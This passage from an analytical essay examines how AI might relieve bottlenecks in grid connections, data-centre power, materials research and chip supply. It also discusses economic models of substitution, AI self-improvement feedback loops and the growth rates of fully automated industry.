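Engineers at the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, took nearly two years to study a large group of requests to connect power projects to the grid. Software from Pearl Street Technologies repeated the study in 10 days and reached "largely similar results", according to a letter from federal energy commissioner David Rosner quoted in pv magazine (2025).

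Rosner described the software as automation, not AI, so most of the gain may belong in the conventional software baseline. The software also had an easier task than the engineers, because it repeated a study whose data they had already collected. Rosner didn't say how the results differed, and a small difference could decide whether a developer has to pay for a new line.

In April 2025, PJM, the largest US grid operator, announced a collaboration with Google and its sister project Tapestry on AI tools for the same task (PJM, 2025). One aim is to combine separate grid models, because planners currently have to enter each change in all of them. PJM has not yet reported how much time the tools save.

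According to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026), studies of how one group of projects would affect the grid took an average of 120 days in the first phase, 183 in the second and 152 in the third, or 455 days in total. If software completed each phase in 10 days, developers would get their results about 14 months sooner. The number of projects fell from 306 in the first phase to 130 in the third. Faster studies could let developers of weak projects withdraw sooner, so engineers would spend less time on them.

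But faster studies can't help the many projects that have finished their studies and are still waiting. Projects totaling about 54 gigawatts have signed or been offered connection agreements, according to PJM, and their progress now depends on permits, supply chains and finance.

Grid operators can also send more power through existing lines. A line heats up as it carries current, and too much heat makes it sag dangerously. Operators often assume hot, still weather when they set the limit on current, although wind and cold air would let the line carry more. Sensors and weather forecasts let them adjust the limit hour by hour, and AI can improve the forecasts. The gain is smallest on hot, still evenings, when demand is often highest.

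#### Data centres that cut demand at peak times

Grid operators normally plan for a data centre to draw its full power at any time. A data centre that reliably uses less at peak times could therefore connect before the operator builds new lines or power stations. Software can cut power use by slowing the GPUs, delaying less urgent jobs or sending work to another region.

The first field trial took place at a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Coskun (2025) reported that software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours while important jobs maintained their required performance. The data centre was the first of ten planned demonstration sites in DCFlex, a programme of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry.

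A second trial, in London in December 2025, tested more difficult requests. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that EPRI and the grid company National Grid sent 22 simulated events to a cluster of 96 GPUs over five days. Some imitated the surge in demand when British television viewers switch on their kettles at half-time. Others imitated a sudden loss of power stations and came without warning. The software had no advance information about when computing jobs would start or finish.

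The cluster met all 200-plus power targets in these events. It cut power use by about 30% within 40 seconds in one emergency and by 40% within about a minute in others. It also sustained cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours. Urgent jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed less urgent ones.

Most of the paper's authors work for Emerald AI, so this is not an independent evaluation. But outside organisations chose the events, and the data centre's operator supplied separate power measurements. The greater uncertainty is about scale. The London cluster drew 130 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt data centre would draw about 7,700 times as much power and would also have to coordinate its cooling and power equipment.

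Emerald AI's software also moved work between two 80-GPU clusters, one in Virginia and one in Illinois. When it limited power in Virginia for three hours, the Illinois cluster took over some of the requests and used 3.1 kilowatts more. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. The requests came from a test program, so the trial didn't show how real customers would react.

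Other vendors make stronger claims with less evidence. CPower (2026) announced a test in which GPU servers used up to 75% less electricity while still meeting their performance commitments. The press release did not say how many GPUs were involved, how long the reduction lasted or how much work the servers had been doing beforehand, so the result may not apply to a busy data centre.

Suppose the grid can supply 750 megawatts to a site at peak times and more at other times. A data centre that always needs full power can be no larger than 750 megawatts, but one that can cut its use by 25% at peak times can be as large as one gigawatt, a third more. Making that cut for three hours a day on 50 days a year would reduce its annual computing by only about 0.4%. Most owners would accept that loss to connect a year earlier.

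Respondents to an EPRI survey of data centres said they could reduce peak demand by 10–30%, according to CNA's *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*. If peak supply is the only limit, those cuts would allow 11–43% more data centre capacity. AI training can pause between saved checkpoints, but people using a chatbot expect an immediate answer. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats most of this user-facing work as impossible to postpone.

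Commercial contracts are stronger evidence than small trials that utilities will rely on flexible demand. Google's head of advanced energy announced in *Google Signs Deal for Demand Response Capacity for Data Centers* (Terrell) that the company has included one gigawatt of flexible demand in long-term contracts with several US utilities. OpenAI has agreed that a planned 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia will draw up to one gigawatt less from the grid during periods of stress. These are promises to reduce demand, and most have not yet been tested in a grid emergency.

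Estimates of the total potential are much larger. The partners in the London trial believe flexible data centres could free more than 2 gigawatts in the United Kingdom, which is preparing for over 6 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. NVIDIA, one of Emerald AI's partners, says existing US grids could supply 100 gigawatts for AI immediately. That is about five times the average power all US data centres used in 2024. Even if the United States has that much unused capacity in most hours, some of it is in places without suitable lines or sites.

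Grid operators also need to control how data centres reduce demand, because a reduction that would otherwise help balance supply and demand can upset that balance if thousands of machines switch off on their own. In July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused data centres to quickly disconnect more than 3 gigawatts of demand, and the region's voltage rose. In June, Trabish (2026) reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data centres still lacked common operating guidelines.

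### Materials research

AI could help find substitutes for scarce materials or better materials for chips. GNoME, a system that Google DeepMind announced in November 2023, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. A stable compound should not readily break down into others, but researchers still have to find out how to make it and whether it is useful.

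The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful, The Stack reported. Many entries placed different metal atoms in a regular order, although those atoms would probably mix at random in a real crystal. A database can therefore list an unrealistic arrangement of a familiar material as a new compound.

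Google replied that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials, according to 404 Media. It also said it had deliberately included known structures with different elements. The first point supports GNoME's ability to predict some real compounds, but neither addresses the criticism that few of the predicted materials have a known use.

#### The A-Lab and its correction

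The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to make predicted materials with robots. Its software planned recipes, robots mixed and heated powders, and X-ray measurements showed what had formed. In 2023, its researchers reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempts in 17 days. A later critique, reported by Chemistry World, concluded that none was new.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues have since corrected the paper. Their *Author Correction* explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because the platform's training data had included it. When they re-examined the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive. The laboratory had still made most of its targets, but it had not shown that it could discover dozens of materials unknown to science.

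#### Self-driving laboratories since then

A newer version of the A-Lab works with materials that air would damage. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to search for materials that conduct lithium ions, for solid-state batteries. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed compositions, analyzed the results and chose the next experiments. The team made and tested 352 samples.

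The agents' first 75 proposals produced one successful sample (1.33%) and their last 75 produced four (5.33%), an increase that could easily be chance. To count as a success, a sample only had to be mostly the intended crystal and conduct more than 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre, while developers of solid batteries usually want at least about 1.

Heating was the slowest step, averaging 21 hours per cycle. The laboratory had two furnaces that could each hold six samples, so heating 352 samples would take at least 26 days even if the AI chose each experiment instantly. Adding a furnace would save more time than using a faster model. People also sealed some samples by hand before the X-ray measurements.

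Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Using a robot doesn't make a furnace heat a sample any faster, so most of the speedup must come from handling many samples at once and working at night. A graduate student may still have to fix the problem when a robot jams or spills something.

#### From prediction to factory

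Bringing a laboratory discovery to market typically takes 10–20 years, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). Suppose an AI model predicts a better insulator for the wiring in chips. The times in this table are invented, but their total falls within that range:

| Stage | Without AI | With AI prediction and a self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting promising compounds | 1 year | 1 week |
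| Making and testing samples | 2 years | 3 months |
| Learning to deposit an even film on whole wafers | 3 years | 3 years |
| Building test chips and checking how they age | 3 years | 3 years |
| Building a plant for the ingredients and requalifying fabs | 3 years | 3 years |
| Total | 12 years | about 9 years |

AI makes the discovery stages about ten times faster, but the insulator reaches customers in only a quarter less time. Most of the development time goes into making the material work with hundreds of other steps and producing it reliably. If AI shortened the last three stages by a third, that would save three years, slightly more than the time it saved on discovery.

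The later stages can take years even for a company with its own fabs. By 2003, Intel had built transistors with a new hafnium-based insulator, but it didn't begin selling processors that used it until 2007. A material that an AI system discovers in late 2026 is therefore unlikely to relieve a chip shortage before the 2030s, unless it can replace an existing material with little testing.

### Which shortages AI can ease soon

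Better yield could help most directly with the HBM shortage. In the earlier example, each layer had a 98% chance of coming through intact. If AI helped raise that to 99%, the share of working twelve-layer stacks would rise from 78% to 89%, and the same wafers would produce 13% more working stacks. Memory makers would still need new factories to meet growing demand. On its earnings call for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Micron said that supply growth depended on large new fabs and that it could not yet see when supply would catch up.

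In logic fabs, better scheduling and maintenance would let TSMC finish more wafers without waiting for a new cleanroom. They could also increase the output of EUV machines. If 100 machines worked 84% of the time instead of 80%, they would produce as much as 105 did before. This is probably the fastest way for AI to ease the EUV shortage, because it uses machines chipmakers already have.

Speeding up the assembly of new EUV machines is harder. ASML plans to ship about 65 standard ones in 2026, little more than one a week, so a robot would repeat each task far less often than in a car factory. Technicians also have to align parts with extreme precision and find out why a new machine doesn't perform as expected. AI could help them diagnose these faults, but there appears to be no published measurement of how much assembly time that saves.

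Flexible demand can ease the wait for grid connections within a few years and can also reduce the need for gas turbines. Utilities build some power stations mainly for a few hours of peak demand. *Key Takeaways* (Nicholas Institute, Duke University, 2026) reports that even modest cuts by data centres at peak times could substantially reduce the new generating capacity the United States needs. A data centre that runs only on its own turbines doesn't provide this benefit, and it still has to buy the turbines.

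AI might help produce more turbines by reducing waste at the foundries that cast their blades. If a foundry scraps 20% of its blades and AI helps it reduce that to 10%, it delivers 12.5% more blades. When Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced the report from the turbine supply workshop in October 2026, the workshop's chair, Edgar Lara-Curzio, spoke of an "immediate need for technologies that improve yields", The Vanguard USA reports. Workshop participants had discussed 3D printing for parts with complex cooling channels, though new parts need long tests before turbine owners trust them.

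Better maintenance could free more blades for new turbines. Many turbines from around 2000 now need major overhauls, which compete with new machines for parts. If overhauls use 40% of a foundry's blades, and monitoring lets owners safely replace a tenth fewer, the foundry can supply about 7% more for new turbines. The workshop also identified a shortage of people skilled in precision casting, coatings and repair. AI could help a new inspector interpret X-rays, but the foundry would still need people or capable robots to make the blades.

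## What happens when one bottleneck after another is relieved

Better memory yields or quicker grid connections would help only until companies ran into the next bottleneck, as chip designers did when the shortage moved from packaging to memory.

### A chain with four stages

Imagine a supply chain that each year has enough lithography for 30 gigawatts of AI hardware, enough packaging for 25, enough memory for 22 and enough power for 20. If no stage can stand in for another, output equals the smallest capacity, 20 gigawatts. Companies then improve one stage at a time by 25%:

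| Improvement | Lithography | Packaging | Memory | Power | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| Power | 30 | 25 | 22 | 25 | 22 |
| Memory | 30 | 25 | 27.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Packaging | 30 | 31.25 | 27.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Power again | 30 | 31.25 | 27.5 | 31.25 | 27.5 |

Together, the four improvements raise output by 37.5%. If all four had applied to a product with only one stage, they would have raised output by 144%. The improvement in packaging adds nothing at first, because packaging and power both limit output to 25 gigawatts and companies have to raise both. But without it, the last improvement in power would have added nothing either.

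A vendor whose software raised memory output by 25% could truthfully report that figure, even though the whole supply chain produced only 14% more. Another 25% increase in memory output would bring the chain's output to 30 gigawatts, after which only more lithography would raise it further.

The speed of expansion also depends on when companies start work on each bottleneck. If each improvement takes two years and companies start on a bottleneck only when they reach it, the fourth improvement arrives after eight years. If they foresee the whole sequence and start all the improvements at once, they have 27.5 gigawatts after two years. But starting early means paying for capacity that may stand idle, which suppliers who remember past gluts are reluctant to do.

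### When one input can partly replace another

A strict chain leaves out substitution. Designers can switch to another packaging technology, or accept slower memory. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. For two equally important inputs, X₁ and X₂, the constant-elasticity formula gives output Y as:

Y = (½X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

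If σ is 0.5, the exponents become −1 and the formula simplifies to:

Y = 2 ÷ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

With one unit of each input, output is 1. Doubling only the first input raises output to 2 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 1.33. As the first input grows without limit, 1/X₁ approaches zero and output approaches 2. The table shows output at several elasticities when the second input stays at one unit.

| Elasticity | First input doubled | First input × 10 | First input unlimited |
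|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict chain) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no limit |

When the elasticity is below one, an unlimited supply of one input therefore brings only a limited gain. The size of the gain also depends on the input's weight in the formula. Suppose the first input stands for all the tasks that AI can do without limit, and σ is 0.5. If those tasks have half the weight, output doubles. At 90% of the weight output rises tenfold, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

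### Weak links and freed effort

The Stanford economist Charles Jones and his co-authors call such tasks *weak links*. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. People do some tasks and machines do others, and a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply.

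They first applied the model to the past and estimated that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for tasks already automated added little on their own, because the tasks that people still did held back total output.

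Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth speeds up only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Even then, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. The dates deserve little trust because the paper is preliminary and Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". Their reasoning about the last weak links depends less on ChatGPT's answers, but it still depends on the elasticity. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones likewise argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

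Many people at AI companies expect far larger effects within years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks.

One reply is that effort freed by automation can move to the remaining bottleneck. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several essential tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others. In EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling.

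Suppose someone spends 10 hours a week on each of four tasks, and a machine takes over one of them completely. The person can now spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three. If output is limited by the task that gets the least done, it rises by a third. If AI takes over three tasks, the person can spend all 40 hours on the last one, and output quadruples. In Gans and Goldfarb's model the gains can be even larger, because output depends on the product of the tasks' qualities.

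How well this works for AI hardware depends on which resources have to move. Money moves easily, and NVIDIA has already directed a lot of it towards memory. An engineer who no longer has to write circuit code can't start casting turbine blades the next week, and a transformer factory can't make memory. AI workers would be more flexible than people, since a company could move thousands of copies of a model from chip design to grid studies in a day, but only if the model can do the new work.

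### More code, but few more releases

Software development offers a way to test these ideas, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

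The study covers tools that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task on their own. With all three, developers made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes. This is the 180% increase for which the study is best known. The gains were larger at earlier stages and much smaller at later ones:

| What developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
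|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. With two equally weighted inputs, that elasticity would limit the total gain to 26%, but their model has several stages and isn't directly comparable.

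The results are also consistent with Gans and Goldfarb's reply. If writing code had taken 23% of developers' time, and they had moved all of that time to reviewing and releasing software, releases would have risen by the same 30%. The study doesn't measure how developers spend their hours, so it can't show whether they didn't move the freed time to those tasks or had little time to free.

Another bottleneck appeared after the apps were released. In four large app stores, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, even though developers published more of them in most of the stores. User reviews did not increase either, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones.

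Early gains could shrink even more in chipmaking than in software, because chipmaking's later stages need fabs and power stations, which are much harder to expand than the time people spend reviewing code. But weak demand is less likely to limit the gains, since chip designers already have buyers for every accelerator they can finish, while most new apps had few users. The estimate of 0.25 comes from the field where AI is most advanced, and Demirer and colleagues warn that it may not apply elsewhere. They also had no data on software that companies write for their own use.

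### When the gains feed back into AI

In all these examples, the improvements came from outside, whereas in a feedback loop AI helps produce them. Forethought adds a software loop to the chip technology and chip production loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the ways people use a finished model.

Forethought then asks whether AI progress would accelerate once AI did all the work in a loop, meaning that each doubling would take less time than the last. Even if doubling times never shorten, AI can still make the hardware supply grow faster than it otherwise would.

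| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Many months to introduce the technology and make the chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 90% |

These percentages are the researchers' rough judgements. They leave out regulation, conflict and other obstacles that people might create, so the overall chances are lower. They also assume full automation, which in chip production means robots that can do everything from mining to running the fab.

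The loops with the longest delays have the best chance of accelerating. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many fabs, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. In software, doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of good ideas, because researchers find the easy ones first.

#### The condition for acceleration

Whether a loop accelerates depends on r, the number of times its output doubles each time its input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research effort eventually makes the technology four times as good. If r is 0.5, the effort has to quadruple before the technology becomes twice as good.

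In the simplest model, AI does all the research, so doubling the quality of AI also doubles the research effort. But ideas get harder to find, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much work and takes twice as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. For AI software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. At 0.4, it takes 2.8 times as long, so the range is too wide to tell whether software progress would accelerate.

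#### What a fixed delay does

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the model produces infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years. No real process can do this, partly because some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. In the next table, every doubling includes a fixed wait, such as the time it takes to train an AI model or build a fab.

| Wait per doubling | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
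|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 3 months | 0.5 months | 3.3 years |
| 3 months | 15 months | 6 months | 3.5 months | 5.8 years |
| 9 months | 21 months | 12 months | 9.5 months | 10.8 years |
| 24 months | 36 months | 27 months | 24.5 months | 23.3 years |

The research speeds up equally in every row. With a three-month wait, progress still becomes much faster. With a two-year wait, ten doublings take 23 years, and the tenth takes only a third less time than the first. A loop that runs through new fabs can therefore satisfy the condition for acceleration and still look like steady industrial growth for a decade or more.

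The table is too pessimistic because it leaves out any progress made during the wait and any shortening of the wait itself. Forethought expects that more capable AI would find ways to shorten it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models research as continuing while an improvement is being incorporated into the next AI system. The model has a *reproduction number*, a term better known from epidemics, which compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above one, and fades if it is below one. In the simplest model, the reproduction number equals r.

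The delay still limits growth, however many researchers work on the problem. During each delay, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number. If that number is 1.2, the effect can grow by up to 44% a year with the six-month delay that Burtsev uses, but by only about 6% a year with a three-year delay, which is typical of a fab.

In Burtsev's basic model, more money or more researchers speed up progress but don't change the reproduction number, so fast progress is not evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop can also cross the threshold long before anyone notices, because amplification starts slowly.

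#### Limits on adding more researchers

Even a loop without a fixed delay may not be able to use all the researchers that AI provides, as Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In his example, engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them join, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

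Better tools raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. For example, an accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time. The outcome depends on how fast such tools improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard models hold. If they improve more slowly than that number grows but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion comes later. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Trammell suggests testing this by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem and comparing their progress.

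### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used published data to estimate whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. In their model it does if:

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency to triple about once a year, meaning that developers need only a third as much computation to train an equally capable model. The number of researchers and the computing power for their experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

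They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time computation or algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7, so each additional point has to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

They compared two of Anthropic's models to see how close AI is to that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

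Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The result is sensitive to the inputs, though. They mention another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency, counting all kinds of software progress, grows tenfold a year. They also mention a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Putting these values into the same formula gives:

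| Productivity gain from AI | Algorithmic efficiency triples each year | Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop comes out above one only when the two highest estimates are combined. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, because engineers reported it themselves and labour is only one input to research. Research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs grow faster and progress doesn't, the return to research is lower. Current evidence therefore suggests that the loop is below one, but not strongly enough to rule out AI crossing that threshold within a few years.

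#### Spurts that end

Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of AI research than at others, and to cause temporary growth spurts. They describe two processes that a model needs one after the other, where AI speeds up only one. If both use the same amount of computation at first, removing one entirely only doubles the overall efficiency. This is again the constant-elasticity formula with σ at 0.5.

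Some improvements also have low ceilings. OpenAI's attention program for its Jalapeño chip already runs at about 89% of the chip's theoretical limit, so further tuning can make it at most 12% faster.

In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number rises slightly above one, then falls below it again as AI approaches the limits of the current approach, so the amplification ends by itself. That short period still leaves AI permanently ahead of where it would have been, and a breakthrough that opened up a new approach could start another such period. Feedback can matter even if it never amplifies itself. In a simulation where the reproduction number stays below one, AI reaches the more distant of two capability thresholds after 74 years instead of 96. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the model, not to forecast dates.

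#### Loops that strengthen each other

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues covers software but not hardware. More capable AI also brings in more money, which pays for more chips, but they focused on the software loop partly because economic loops like this one are slower.

Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves separately can sustain each other. Suppose that each improvement by one of two research groups leads to further improvements worth 70% of it in the same group and 40% of it in the other. Alone, each group would have a reproduction number of 0.7, too low to sustain amplification, but together their reproduction number is 1.1. Burtsev applies this to competing laboratories. The same mathematics applies to software and chip research, since better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments.

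*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links between research fields, together with the money that growth makes available for further research. In a simple simulation where AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

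Jones and Tonetti's most extreme simulation takes until about 2060 to reach the same point. Both groups accept that tasks complement each other and that automation feeds back into research. Much of their disagreement is about how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks, which neither model can settle. Evidence from factories and construction sites would help more, and so far there is little sign of automation there at the speed Davidson and colleagues require.

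### Why software gains may come first

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, partly because AI companies can observe how their own researchers work and generate the training data themselves. These companies also have a strong incentive to start with software because it has the shortest delays.

Software gains can partly replace hardware. If algorithmic efficiency triples, a developer can train an equally capable model on a third as many chips, without waiting for a new fab or electrical transformer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective computation grows roughly tenfold, and software contributes nearly half of the progress. If AI doubled the pace of software progress, efficiency would grow ninefold a year. To get the same gain from hardware instead,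 capacity would have to grow about tenfold a year, which is far beyond any plan by ASML, TSMC or the memory makers.

Developers wouldn't necessarily buy fewer chips as a result. When AI becomes cheaper to run, people may use more of it, and developers have so far used better algorithms to build more capable models instead of saving on hardware. Software research also needs a lot of hardware, and AI researchers can't discover better algorithms any faster if they have to wait for available chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

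Some algorithms also help only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which algorithmic progress improves AI only as long as there is enough training computation to use it, so once algorithms get ahead of the hardware, further discoveries don't help until more chips arrive. They describe recent evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. It is unclear whether large models inherently benefit more, or whether researchers looked for ideas that suited their growing supply of chips.

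Burtsev shows how such a hardware limit could interrupt progress. He assumes that the most capable AI in his model needs 100 times as much computation as an earlier stage. If the available hardware supports eight times what the earlier stage needs, progress is never delayed. If it supports only twice as much, AI reaches the earlier stage on time, but further progress has to wait for more hardware. Hardware in his model grows by about 28% a year, so a hundredfold increase takes 18 years. At the recent pace of 3.3-fold a year, it would take less than four years. The wait therefore depends heavily on whether chipmakers can keep expanding quickly.

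Forethought describes three ways the loops might follow one another. In its gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress, which speeds up only as robots expand chip production. In its bumpy scenario, software progress accelerates until effective computation has grown about a thousandfold, which would take three years at the recent pace. Software progress then slows, and the hardware loops start with most of their long delays intact. In its rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and before progress slows, the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and fabs much faster. 80,000 Hours suggests that the loops beyond algorithms may take five to 20 years to play out, which fits the gradual and bumpy scenarios better than the rapid one.

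## How fast fully automated industry could grow

No industry, including chip production, runs without people in 2026, but several researchers have calculated how fast industry could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Their doubling times start from the day full automation becomes possible and are not forecasts of when that will happen.

### AI-directed workers, then robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first, AI does the planning and people still do the physical work. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they worked and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

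| Source of the gain | Factor | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers move to physical work once AI does their jobs |

The three factors multiply to 12, rounded to about 10. The first two probably overlap, because top firms owe part of their lead to better workers. Even well-directed workers need machines. A foundry with twice as many workers can't cast twice as many turbine blades if its furnaces are already full.

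In the second stage, robots can do every physical task, so they can build more robots and the factories that make them. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's technology and cheap AI labour.

One way to estimate how fast fully automated industry could grow is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. Each year, US manufacturers add value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If they made only buildings and equipment, they would need about two years to produce as much as they own. Running day and night under better management could reduce this to a year or less.

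The other way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average pace would do about $240,000 of manual work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one to two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

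Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. Based on learning curves in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, nine doublings would take 5.25 years instead of nine. In a third stage, very small machines might double in days or weeks. The evidence comes from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, but nobody has yet designed a machine that can do the same.

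### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online essays. He used *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) reports that Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by only about two percentage points.

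The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Imagine an economy that produces only steel and machines. To make $100 million of machines a year, it needs $50 million of steel, $80 million of machinery in its machine factories and another $40 million in its steel mills. So $120 million of machinery produces $100 million of new machinery a year, and the stock grows at a rate of:

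100 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.83 a year

If new machines start work at once, the stock of machinery doubles in about 10 months. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, $12 million of the output goes to replacing it, and doubling takes about 11 months. The economy can grow this fast only if it keeps a third of its machinery in steel mills. Some mills would stand idle if the share were larger, and the machine factories would run short of steel if it were smaller.

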